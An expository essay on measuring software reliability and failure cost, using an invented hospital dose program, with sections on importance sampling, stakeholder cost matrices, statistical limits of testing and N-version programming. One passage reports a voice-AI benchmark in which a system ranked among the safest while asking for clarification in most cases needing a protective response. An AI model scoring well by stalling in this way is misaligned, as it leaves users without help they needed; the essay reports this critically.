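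## Weighting each failure by its cost

A probability of failure treats a blank screen and a fatal overdose alike, as one failure each. To tell them apart, let c(x) be the cost of whatever the program gets wrong on input x, with c(x) = 0 if it gets nothing wrong. As before, q(x) is the share of demands that bring input x. Then:

expected failure cost = Σ q(x) · c(x), summed over all inputs x

This is the average cost of failures per demand. If every failure costs 1, the sum is the probability of failure per demand, so ordinary reliability is the special case in which all failures are equally bad. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) starts from the set of inputs on which a program fails. A proof has to show that this set is empty, while reliability depends on how much of real use falls inside it. Expected failure cost also takes into account how bad the failure is on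 each input in the set.

The original dose program gives up to 200 milligrams too much to patients who weigh between 80 and 100 kilograms. Suppose each excess milligram does $1 of harm, and all weights in that range are equally common. A failure then costs $100 on average. On the adult ward, where one patient in five is in the range, the expected failure cost is $20 per dose. On the children's ward, where only one patient in a thousand is in the range, it is 10 cents.

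### A program that refuses and a program that overdoses

Suppose a hospital can buy either of two new dose programs. All the figures are invented.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | It refuses a valid prescription, and a pharmacist works out the dose by hand | It gives an overdose without any warning |
| How often | 1 prescription in 1,000 | 1 prescription in 1,000,000 |
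| Cost of one failure | $10 of staff time | $5 million |
| Expected failure cost per prescription | $0.01 | $5 |

B fails a thousand times less often than A but costs 500 times as much. To match A, it would have to overdose no more than 0.01 / 5,000,000 of the time, which is two prescriptions in a billion. (Whether anyone could show by testing that a failure is so rare is a separate problem.)

The hospital does not need exact figures to make this choice. If B's failure probability is right, A is cheaper as long as an overdose costs more than $10,000, so people could disagree widely about that cost and still agree on which program to buy.

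A is cheaper because its failures are visible and someone can correct them. Developers judged by this measure therefore have a reason to turn silent failures into visible ones. Suppose B's developers add a check that refuses any dose outside the usual range. The check stops 999 of every 1,000 overdoses, but it also refuses one valid prescription in 2,000. The remaining overdoses cost half a cent per prescription, and so do the needless refusals. The check lowers B's expected failure cost from $5 to one cent per prescription, but someone who looked only at reliability would reject it because B now fails about 500 times as often.

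Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, splits the expected loss into three factors, which makes the role of such a check explicit:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of that harm

The check doesn't change the first factor, since B still miscalculates one dose in a million, but it reduces the second from 1 to one in 1,000. The check's needless refusals are a second kind of failure with a separate loss. Srivastava notes that each factor needs its own evidence. Testers can measure the first by running the system as people would use it, but for the second they have to make it fail on purpose and see whether the safeguards work. The formula is true by definition, but nobody has yet tested whether the framework leads to better decisions. The formula also covers only harm that follows from a failure. If a doctor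 prescribes the wrong drug and the program calculates the dose correctly, the sum doesn't include the loss.

A program can get a good score by refusing to do anything, as happened in a test of AI voice systems. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) ranks 32 systems and variants by accuracy and by severity-weighted risk, with weights from 1 for friction in the service to 10 for threats to life. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order. Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni was among the three safest systems although its strict accuracy was 9 per cent. It asked for clarification in 73 per cent of the cases that called for a protective response.

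The remedy is to count each refusal at its actual cost. A dose program that refused every prescription would cost $10 per use, a thousand times as much as A and twice as much as B. So on these figures, and assuming pharmacists make no mistakes, even B is better than having them do all the work. But the cost of a refusal can be hard to estimate. If a patient needs the drug within minutes, it is much more than $10. In the voice test, changing the penalty for putting off a decision changed the order in the middle of the ranking.

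### From tolerance to cost

Weighting failures grew out of attempts to relax the yes-or-no verdict on each output. In *An extended domain-based model of software reliability*, Weiss and Weyuker (1988) defined reliability as a generalisation of the probability that software is correct. Their definition combines the operational profile with a *tolerance function*, which sets the acceptable level of correctness. Different tolerance functions give different measures of reliability. For example, if a hospital tolerates doses up to 100 milligrams too high, the original dose program fails only for patients above 90 kilograms. If patients' weights are spread evenly, its probability of failure on the adult ward falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Like Rinard's limit on the size of an error, this tolerance treats all larger errors alike.

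In the same year, Susan Sherer approached the problem from a business perspective. Her dissertation, *Methodology for the assessment of software risk* (1988), distinguishes *exposure*, the size of the loss a failure could cause, from *risk*, the expected value of that loss, and estimates both for each module of a system. In *A cost-effective approach to testing* (1991), she divides the work into three steps. An analyst first studies the system's surroundings, almost without looking at the software, to find out what could go wrong and how much it would cost. The analyst then works back through the specification to find which modules could cause each loss, taking into account how much people will use each module. Finally, a reliability model gives the likelihood that each module fails.

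Sherer's book *Software Failure Risk* (1992) applies the method to a commercial loan system, a security system for transferring funds, and a system for paying bills. These cases are convenient because most of the losses are already measured in money, whereas the first step would be much harder for a hospital.

Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos (1993), in *On some reliability estimation problems in random and partition testing*, added the cost of errors to an existing reliability model. They used it to compare two ways of testing a program, one that draws inputs at random and one that divides the inputs into groups and tests each group. For each method, they asked how low an upper bound the tester could confidently put on the cost-weighted failures. The statistician Walter Gutjahr (1995), in *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation*, defined unreliability more generally,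 as the expected cost of failures under the operational profile. His measure includes as special cases both Weiss and Weyuker's measure and one that E. C. Nelson proposed in 1973.

In *Using Failure Cost Information for Testing and Reliability Assessment* (1996), Weyuker added failure costs to an earlier measure of reliability. Weyuker also added them to algorithms that automatically generate load tests, which check how a system performs under heavy use.

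### Testing the expensive demands more often

A tester can estimate the expected failure cost by running the program on demands drawn from its operational profile, adding up the cost of the failures, and dividing by the number of tests. This works badly if most of the cost comes from rare demands, because the tester will hardly ever run them. Gutjahr's solution was *importance sampling*, a technique for estimating the probability of rare events. The tester runs the costly demands more often than they occur in real use, then gives each failure among them less weight to compensate.

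Suppose 99 per cent of a hospital's prescriptions are for adults and 1 per cent are for newborns. A wrong dose costs $1,000 for an adult and $99,000 for a newborn. The tester decides to spend half of the tests on each group:

| | Adults | Newborns |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real prescriptions | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Share of tests | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of a failure (real share divided by test share) | 1.98 | 0.02 |
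| Cost of a failure | $1,000 | $99,000 |
| Weight times cost | $1,980 | $1,980 |

Newborns are 50 times as common in the tests as in the hospital, so each failure on a newborn has a weight of 1/50. To get the estimate, the tester adds up the values in the last row for all failures and divides the total by the number of tests.

Suppose the program, unknown to the tester, gets the dose wrong for one adult in 1,000 and one newborn in 100. Its true expected failure cost is 0.99 × 0.001 × $1,000 + 0.01 × 0.01 × $99,000 = $0.99 + $9.90 = $10.89. In 10,000 tests drawn from the operational profile, about 100 would be for newborns. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of these fails, in which case the tester would estimate about $1. If one failed, the estimate would be about $11, and if two failed, about $21.

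If the tester splits the 10,000 tests evenly, about five adults and 50 newborns get a wrong dose. The estimate is 55 × $1,980 / 10,000, or $10.89. It would vary from one set of tests to the next, with a standard deviation of about $1.46, compared with $9.90 for ordinary testing. Ordinary testing would need about 46 times as many tests to be as precise.

The reweighting makes the estimate *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. Many ways of dividing the tests would give an unbiased estimate, and Gutjahr worked out which one makes the estimate vary least. If the tester has no reason to expect more failures in one group than another, each group's share of the tests should be proportional to how common the group is multiplied by the cost of a failure in it. Here that product is $990 for both groups, so each gets half the tests. A tester who suspected that the program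 was worse for newborns should give them more than half.

This method can mislead if the tester leaves out a kind of demand that does occur, because no weighting can account for failures that were never observed. It can also mislead if the tester runs a common demand very seldom, since that demand's weight becomes so large that a single failure can dominate the estimate. The weights depend on the real shares, so the tester still needs to know them.

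Ray and Thakkar reduce the number of tests needed by combining sampling with proof. In their example, a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up about 0.57 per cent of its use. Their tool, DiSE, proves in one step that the monitor is correct on all inputs below 50. It then samples only the rest, where each test is 176 times as informative as one drawn from all inputs. On programs whose failures are rare and close together, DiSE needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling for the same guarantee. It estimates how often a condition holds and ignores how serious each failure is, but the same approach would suit program B if a proof could show that its overdoses occur only with a few kinds of prescription.

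### When the hospital and the patient bear different costs

The expected failure cost of program B is $5 per prescription, but this figure does not show who pays it. Mili and Sheldon proposed a measure that does in *Measuring reliability as a mean failure cost* (2007) and developed the case for it in *Challenging the mean time to failure* (2009). The *mean time to failure* is how long a system runs on average before it fails. At 1,000 prescriptions a day, A fails about once a day and B about once in three years. Mili and Sheldon object that such a figure does not reflect how much each *stakeholder*, meaning anyone who stands to lose from a failure, has at stake. It also does not reflect that some requirements matter more than others, even to the same person.

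To compute the *mean failure cost*, each stakeholder fills in one row of a matrix, entering what he or she would lose if the program broke each requirement. Suppose there are two requirements, that the program answers every valid prescription and that it never gives an overdose. Suppose also that patients seldom find out why they were harmed, so the hospital pays on average only $5,000 of the $5 million that an overdose costs:

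| Stakeholder | Loss from a refusal | Loss from an overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $10 | $5,000 |
| Patients | $0 | $4,995,000 |

Multiplying this matrix by the probabilities of breaking each requirement gives a cost for each stakeholder. The probabilities for program A are 0.001 and 0:

- hospital: 10 × 0.001 + 5,000 × 0 = $0.01
- patients: 0 × 0.001 + 4,995,000 × 0 = $0

For program B they are 0 and 0.000001:

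- hospital: 10 × 0 + 5,000 × 0.000001 = $0.005
- patients: 0 × 0 + 4,995,000 × 0.000001 = $4.995

B costs the hospital half as much as A, but it costs everyone combined 500 times as much. A hospital that considered only its own budget would buy B. If a court made the hospital pay more than $10,000 for each overdose, it would be better off with A.

The matrix also shows who gains from checking the software, something else Mili and Sheldon find missing from the mean time to failure. Suppose someone offers to prove that a repaired version of B never gives an overdose. At 100,000 prescriptions a year, the repair and the proof would save patients $499,500 a year but the hospital only $500, so the hospital would have little financial reason to pay for them, however cheap proofs have become.

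The same multiplication can also start from the attacks that cause failures. This takes two more matrices. One gives the chance that the program breaks each requirement when a particular component fails, and the other gives the chance that a particular kind of attack disables each component. Multiplying all the matrices by the likelihood of each kind of attack gives a cost for each stakeholder.

### Which fault to fix first

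Developers usually know of more faults than they have time to repair. Sherer's distinction between exposure and risk helps them choose. Here are four invented faults in one hospital program:

| What the fault does | How often | Cost each time | Expected cost per prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen freezes for a minute | 1 in 200 | $2 | $0.01 |
| The label lacks the patient's name | 1 in 5,000 | $100 | $0.02 |
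| A newborn gets an adult dose | 1 in 2 million | $4 million | $2 |
| The program erases every dose record | 1 in 10 billion | $50 million | $0.005 |

The fault that affects newborns should be fixed first, because it causes 98 per cent of the expected cost, though only about one failure in 10,000. Ranking the faults by number of complaints would put the frozen screen first, and ranking them by exposure would put the erased records first, even though those contribute least to the expected cost. In Adams's figures for IBM, a few faults caused most of the failures. Costs can be even more concentrated, and in different faults from those that cause the most failures.

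The effort each repair takes also matters. At 100,000 prescriptions a year, the frozen screen costs $1,000 a year. If a programmer can fix it in an hour for $100, the repair pays for itself in about five weeks. Making sure the program can never erase the records might take months and save $500 a year. This comparison ignores the new faults that repairs often introduce.

Managers can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop testing. *A cost-benefit stopping criterion for statistical testing* predicts the number and cost of failures in the field from a system's expected reliability, the number of copies in use and how much people will use them. Testing is worth continuing while it saves more than it costs. If a fault that costs a cent per prescription loses one hospital $1,000 a year, it loses a thousand such hospitals $1 million, which would pay for a lot more testing.

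Stoelinga and Timmer's *Interpreting a Successful Testing Process* offers a related measure, the expected number of faults left after a program has passed its tests, with each fault weighted by its severity. Their example is a drinks machine that should give tea or coffee for 20 cents. Before testing, there is a 5 per cent chance that this part of the machine is faulty. If it is faulty, it gives a wrong response 40 per cent of the time, so after two correct responses the chance of a fault falls to 1.9 per cent. These two tests, along with one successful test of what the machine does after serving a coffee, lower the weighted total for the whole machine from 10 to 9.16.

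This figure helps in choosing tests, but it isn't an expected failure cost, because it counts faults and not how often people run into them. Unless someone has already adjusted the weights for usage, a fault has the same weight whether a thousand people a day put in 20 cents or nobody does. Stoelinga and Timmer also admit that the probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

### What the calculation assumes

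Weyuker returned to the subject at AT&T's research laboratories in *Difficulties measuring software risk in an industrial environment* (2001), warning that multiplying a probability by a cost may be much harder in practice than it looks, partly because it takes detailed information that people do not normally have. For example, the hospital needs to know how often B gives an overdose, especially when overdoses are very rare.

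Weighting failures also requires putting a pharmacist's time and a patient's injury on one scale, and the choice of scale can decide the result. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark for medical advice from AI models, gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24, which its designers chose because they kept the ranking of the models stable. If the hospital used these weights for its two dose programs, counting a refusal as mild and an overdose as severe, A would score 0.001 and B 0.000024, so B would look about 40 times better. A comes out ahead only if an overdose is more than a thousand times as bad as a refusal. A hospital that used the benchmark's weights would buy the wrong program, though the weights can still suit the benchmark, which scores a selected set of cases and does not try to estimate how often harm occurs in practice.

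Srivastava avoids part of this problem by using the formula only for harms measured in numbers, such as money or hours of lost service. Srivastava records other harms separately and forbids some whatever the benefit. This is more honest than inventing a price for a patient's dignity, but someone must still weigh the two kinds of harm against each other. Putting a value on a death raises further difficulties.

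The sum may also overstate the total cost if two requirements overlap. For example, an overdose of 950 milligrams breaks both the rule that no dose may exceed 800 milligrams and the rule that the program must follow the dosing formula. If a stakeholder enters the full loss under both rules, the mean failure cost includes that loss twice.

Failures that happen together can also cost more than the same number spread over time. Suppose program B handles a million prescriptions a year and so gives one overdose a year on average. Another program handles just as many, but gives a thousand overdoses on a single day one year in a thousand and none in the other years. If each overdose costs $5 million, both programs have an expected failure cost of $5 per prescription. But a hospital can't treat a thousand overdoses in a day as well as it can treat one, so the second program would probably do more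 harm.

Even the cost of a refusal depends on how many other refusals there are. The check that the developers added to B makes about 500 needless refusals for every overdose it stops. Staff who see so many false alarms may start to override refusals without looking. If they let through one in 500 of the overdoses the check has caught, the program's expected failure cost doubles from one cent to two.

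## How far a probability of failure can be measured

The hospital's dose program B gives silent overdoses, and it is the better buy only if they occur on no more than two prescriptions in a billion. A tester would naturally run it on realistic prescriptions and count the overdoses. If the program meets that limit, there will probably be none, so the tester has to judge the overdose rate from a long run without any overdoses.

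### What a run without failures shows

If a program fails with probability p on each test, and the tests don't affect one another, it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.01, it would pass 300 in a row about 5 per cent of the time. A tester who has just watched 300 passes can therefore rule out anything worse than 0.01, with a risk of about one in twenty that luck has hidden a worse program. For any other confidence level C, the tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run has probability 1 − C:

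(1 − p)^n = 1 − C, which gives p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

If a program passes n independent, randomly chosen tests without failing, then with confidence C its failure probability is at most p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n). For large n, this bound is very close to 3/n at 95 per cent confidence and 4.6/n at 99 per cent.

Showing that program B's probability of failure is at most two in a billion takes 1.5 billion tests without a failure at 95 per cent confidence, or 2.3 billion at 99 per cent. A hospital with 1,000 prescriptions a day would take about 4,100 years to collect 1.5 billion. If a single overdose occurred during testing, the 95 per cent bound would rise to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, and the same claim would require 2.4 billion tests.

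The 95 per cent means that the method lets through at most one in twenty of the programs that are worse than the limit, not that this particular program has a 95 per cent chance of being within it. If a firm's programs all fail on one demand in 50, about one in 400 of them will pass 300 tests by luck, and those will still fail on one demand in 50.

### One failure in a billion hours

For software that runs continuously, testing is counted in hours of operation instead of number of tests. The usual limit for catastrophic failures in airliners is one in a billion hours. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that software meets it takes three billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even with this limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance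 of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so one copy on test would take 1.14 million years to produce its first failure. Ten copies, about as many as they thought anyone could afford, would take 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Each of these tests would yield only one failure, which is very little to base an estimate on.

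Butler and Finelli concede that testing can take far less time if a system receives inputs rarely, which matters for the hospital. The flight-control system in their example handles ten inputs a second, and nobody can test it faster than it runs. If a system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing would fall to 1.3 years. With one input a month, it would fall to 16 days. They set such cases aside because slow systems usually need longer for each input and are seldom real-time systems. But a dose program is idle most of the day, and a computer can run a year of its prescriptions in minutes.

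### Why a debugging record doesn't help much

Software rarely gets through a long run of tests without failing at first. When it fails, programmers repair the fault and testing continues. *Reliability-growth models* estimate the latest version's reliability from the lengthening gaps between failures, which would save testers from starting again after each repair.

Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 with one fault removed to 0.0008 with six removed, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. To meet the flight-control target, it would have to fall to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, which would take 23 repairs if the line continued. But the twenty-third fault would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last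 fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates rest on the favourable assumption that a line through six points continues into a region where nobody has any data.

Littlewood and Strigini show the same problem at much lower levels of reliability. A command and control system failed for the fortieth time after 6,380 seconds of testing, and a reliability growth model then estimated 289 seconds to the next failure. By the 130th failure, the system had run for 74,364 seconds and the estimate was 1,054 seconds. Nearly twelve times as much testing had increased the estimated time to the next failure less than fourfold. The faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

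In safety-critical software, the last repair is a particular worry because it could have made the program worse by any amount, and the failures before it give no information about how much. A cautious assessor therefore counts only the time the program has run without failure since that repair. Daniels and Tudor, who otherwise distrust these statistics, agree that 10,000 hours without a failure are much better evidence than 10,000 hours with ten failures and ten repairs, although neither program has a known fault at the end.

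### What a Bayesian can conclude

In Littlewood and Strigini's simplest case, a Bayesian observer has no idea what the failure rate λ is and treats every value alike. A program with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so after t₀ clean hours the observer weights each λ by that amount. Averaging e^(−λt), the chance of surviving t more hours, over those weights gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

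After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about one chance in a thousand of running another million. It would have to run for a billion hours without a failure before it had an even chance of running another billion.

They admit that nobody is quite that ignorant, so they asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to give a program an even chance of lasting a million hours after testing it for only a thousand. The observer had to give it a 46 per cent chance before the test in one of their examples and 49.9 per cent in another, so the test hardly raised the observer's confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference shows that an assessor who can defend a high probability that the program is fault-free does better, but most of the confidence still comes from that starting figure.

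That starting figure might come from the developers' record. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a development method succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2) if it has succeeded on all n earlier projects and nobody knew anything about it before those. After ten successes in ten projects, the next program has one chance in twelve of missing its target. This calculation also assumes that somebody knows the ten earlier programs met their targets.

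*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) returned to the subject and found the basic message of the earlier work still valid. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt now lay in the simulation and in the *oracle*, the means of deciding whether each answer is right. Other writers had taken the earlier work to set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The 2011 paper denied this and said that the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. Meanwhile requirements had become stricter, from a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand for the protection system of Sizewell B to 10⁻⁹ for that of a newer reactor design proposed for Britain.

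Aviation regulators avoid this problem by not asking for a probability of software failure. Their software standard, DO-178C, gives no guidance on predicted failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini uncharitably paraphrase its predecessor as requiring a very low probability of failure, which nobody can prove, and therefore accepting another method that is insufficient. Daniels and Tudor respond that in nearly 30 years of service, no airliner on a passenger flight was lost because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements.

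About 27,000 commercial jets were in service in 2021. If each flew roughly 3,300 hours a year, the rate implied by the example of 1,000 aircraft, the fleet would log about 90 million hours annually and take 33 years to reach three billion. That record is therefore about the size needed for a claim of one in a billion, though somewhat short because the fleet used to be smaller. But it pools many different programs and versions, excludes accidents caused by wrong requirements, and became available only after passengers had flown on the aircraft.

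### Where the assumptions fail

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes tests of a control algorithm already in service, which ran at 320 a second on each processor core. At that speed, 32 cores would finish the 1.5 billion tests for program B in about 41 hours. The hospital's difficulty is therefore checking the conditions under which the formula holds, rather than running enough tests.

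*The tests must match real use.* If the tests leave out a kind of prescription that makes up a share d of real prescriptions, the failure probability in use can be as high as the tested bound plus d. For example, one prescription in a million might be for a patient whose weight arrives in pounds from another hospital's records, a case no tester thought of. After 1.5 billion tests without a failure, the failure probability in use could still be one in a million, 500 times the target.

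Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give a similar case. In some critical software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode, and the program stops doing its normal job. The supplier's operating records won't include that combination. If it occurs now and then in a customer's new application, the program will fail there, even if the two patterns of use are otherwise the same. They conclude that the old and new profiles must be identical, "not merely similar". Going by the arithmetic, it seems enough for the mismatch to be small compared with the failure probability in question. For a target of one in a thousand, a mismatch of one in 100,000 hardly matters. For a target of two in a billion, this milder rule doesn't help, because nobody knows a hospital's prescriptions that exactly.

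They also describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a critical product and has logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. The exact sequence of inputs between one start-up and the next shutdown will practically never recur, and they see no way to show that future use will match the logged use. Exact recurrence seems unnecessary, since a pollster can learn about an electorate without questioning the same people twice. But the logs do have to represent how the new product will use the operating system, just as a pollster has to sample the right electorate, and it is hard to see how the client could show this for logs from other products.

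*Somebody must notice every failure.* If the oracle misses half the wrong answers, the bound doubles. If it always misses one kind of failure, the bound doesn't cover that kind. Checking also takes most of the effort. Ashmore's control algorithm alone could process about a million cases a second on each core, but the oracle, a runnable version of a formal specification, reduced this to 320. In real use, failures can also go unrecorded. A nurse who sees 950 milligrams on the screen and gives 800 may never report the error. If software that reads mammograms misses a tumour, nobody may find out for years.

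*One test must not influence the next.* A program with a memory can still meet this condition if the tester counts a longer stretch of use as one test. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a safety function that acts when a temperature rises too fast. It has to remember earlier readings, but if it starts afresh for each sequence of readings, the whole sequence can count as one input. It can be hard to establish whether a program does start afresh. They repeat a story about Linux, which leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up and uses the leftovers to produce random numbers, so a restart doesn't remove all traces of earlier use. Somebody tidied this up by setting the memory to zero, and the random numbers stopped working properly.

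The same assumption lies behind testing many copies at once. Statistically, a million copies running for an hour each count the same as one copy running for a million hours. Daniels and Tudor object that the million short runs give no assurance that the program will last for two hours. None of those runs would reveal a fault that fills up the memory after three hours.

*The software and its surroundings must stay as they were.* A new version of the program needs a new set of tests, as does a machine-learned component after retraining. The hospital can repeat its 41-hour test for each update, but a supplier who relies on ten years of customer experience can't repeat those ten years. People also may not know what the surroundings include. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who had taken care to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that their software had none. The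 assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

### Writing the program several times

Engineers build very reliable hardware from ordinary parts by installing several and taking a majority vote. *N-version programming* does the same with software: separate teams write versions of the same program, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently of one another, at least two fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. For a system that runs once a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that this gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, and testers could feasibly check that each version fails only once in a million runs. Without independence, they add, the hourly failure probability could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

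Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tests whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification, and an earlier experiment had helped remove ambiguities from it. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version to avoid filtering out shared faults. The versions then ran on a million more tests, and their answers were checked against those of a heavily tested twenty-eighth program.

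Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a line in two ways, with the angle at the chosen point either 0 or 180 degrees. One version failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults in the preliminary analysis occurred at both universities.

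Voting still reduced failures. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that a single version failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average and a vote of three on 0.004 per cent, about 17 times less often. Les Hatton, whom Daniels and Tudor cite, calculated a smaller improvement from the same data, a factor of five to nine. If the versions had failed independently, a vote of three would have failed on about one input in a million, some 40 times less often than it did.

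The reply quotes and answers objections from Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method at UCLA, and three of his former students. They called the programming casual, the acceptance test too short and the problem too small, and they reported only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed during their own later project. Knight and Leveson answer that UCLA had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make versions fail on the same input, which makes the vote fail. They found no sign that UCLA had tested whether versions fail independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, had taken part in a NASA experiment that did test this, with 20 versions and 921,000 inputs, and it also found that the versions did not fail independently.

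On the evidence they quote, Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument about independence, but another objection, from Mark Joseph, deserves more weight than they give it. Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of versions make *similar* errors, because if they all disagree, the system can detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson reply that a program which produces no answer has still failed, and that otherwise anyone could make a program perfectly reliable by having it always stop. They are right about reliability. For the hospital, though, a refusal does far less harm than an overdose, so three dose programs that disagree and refuse are much better than three that agree on 950 milligrams. For an interceptor that has to launch in time, a refusal may be almost as bad as a wrong answer.

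The experiment used short programs written mostly by students, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this problem. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, later described the correlation of faults as still a matter of debate (Lyu was one of the critics). But more experiments can't justify the very low figures. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no coincident failures, and a tester who then assumed independence would estimate the risk about 300 times too low. Refuting independence at such levels would take centuries of testing, and no amount of testing could confirm it.

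Interest in N-version programming has returned because language models write programs cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that the cost of writing each version was a major obstacle and that people are now experimenting with many versions of one specification. *N-version programming moves the goal posts* (Jones, 2026), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, compares the older results with psychology experiments on American undergraduates, which critics have long faulted for their narrow range of subjects. The comparison is fair, but models won't necessarily do better, since many copies of one model are a narrower group than 27 students. Measuring the models' shared failures with the method of Nogueira and colleagues is more useful than guessing whether they will.

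### Targets that tests can reach

Much safety software has easier targets than an airliner's. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels*. An annex to it gives the amount of failure-free experience that would support each level for software that already exists. These are its figures for 95 per cent confidence, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce them:

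| Level | Failures allowed per demand | Clean demands needed | Failures allowed per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

Every entry comes from applying the 3/n rule to the strict end of the band. Ladkin and Littlewood apply it to the lenient end and get amounts one tenth as large. A simulator can run enough demands to test even for level 4 when software acts on demand, but software that runs continuously needs about 340 years on a single copy even for level 1.

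The annex offers only guidance, and Ladkin and Littlewood think it offers too little. Assessors had told them of many developers who wanted to use their operating hours to look up a level in the table without checking any of the conditions. The standard sets a reliability target for a safety function that depends on software and recommends methods for developing the software, but it doesn't require anyone to show that the software meets the target. Ladkin and Littlewood think such demonstrations should be routine, but they know of very few.

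When Sizewell B applied for its licence, its computerised shutdown system had been tested intensively, but the tests were not representative of real demands, so nobody could apply the formula. Littlewood reports that experts weighed all the evidence and agreed that it supported a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, but not the original target of one in 10,000. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety showed that one in 1,000 was enough. Representative testing followed after licensing. At 99 per cent confidence, it takes 4,600 demands without a failure to show one in 1,000, and 46,000 to show one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing plants with separate backup systems, as at Sizewell B, so that nobody has to believe an extreme claim about software.

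Ashmore gives an example in which even a rough estimate of software's failure probability would help. An accident happens if part C fails, with probability 10⁻⁵, or if part B and its backup A both fail. B fails with probability 10⁻², and A is software. Engineers who can't put a number on software sometimes enter an absurdly small one, such as 10⁻³¹. The calculation then attributes nearly all the risk to C, so they spend their effort there. If A really fails with probability 10⁻², A and B fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, ten times the risk from C. An estimate of A to within a factor of ten would have led the engineers to work on A and B instead.

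Testers can try every possible input of a small program, which is better than sampling because it gives a yes-or-no verdict, as a proof would. Ashmore calculates that 32 cores could try all of the roughly 134 million inputs of a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings within a day. The original dose program has only 198 inputs if nurses enter whole kilograms. For a monitor with too many inputs to try, it may be enough to test every input on which it should act and to check separately that it doesn't act when it shouldn't.

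### An insurance premium from a confidence bound

Once a tester has a bound on the failure probability, it is tempting to multiply it by the cost of a failure. Voas, Voas and Miller, in *A Model for Assessing the Liability of Seemingly Correct Software*, proposed this in the early 1990s as a way to price insurance. After T tests without a failure, the premium for one run of the program is

premium = loss × [1 − (1 − C)^(1/T)] + profit

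For a possible loss of $1 million and ten clean tests, leaving out the profit, the formula gives:

| Confidence C | Bound on the failure probability | Premium for one run |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.499 | $499,000 |
| 99% | 0.369 | $369,000 |
| 95% | 0.259 | $259,000 |
| 50% | 0.067 | $67,000 |

Voas and colleagues stop at 95 per cent, and the last row continues their formula. They say the price falls because an insurer who asks for less confidence accepts more of the risk and so can charge less. But an insurer who accepts more risk ought to charge more, and their formula would make the cover free when C is zero. The program and the tests are the same in every row, so the chance of having to pay is also the same.

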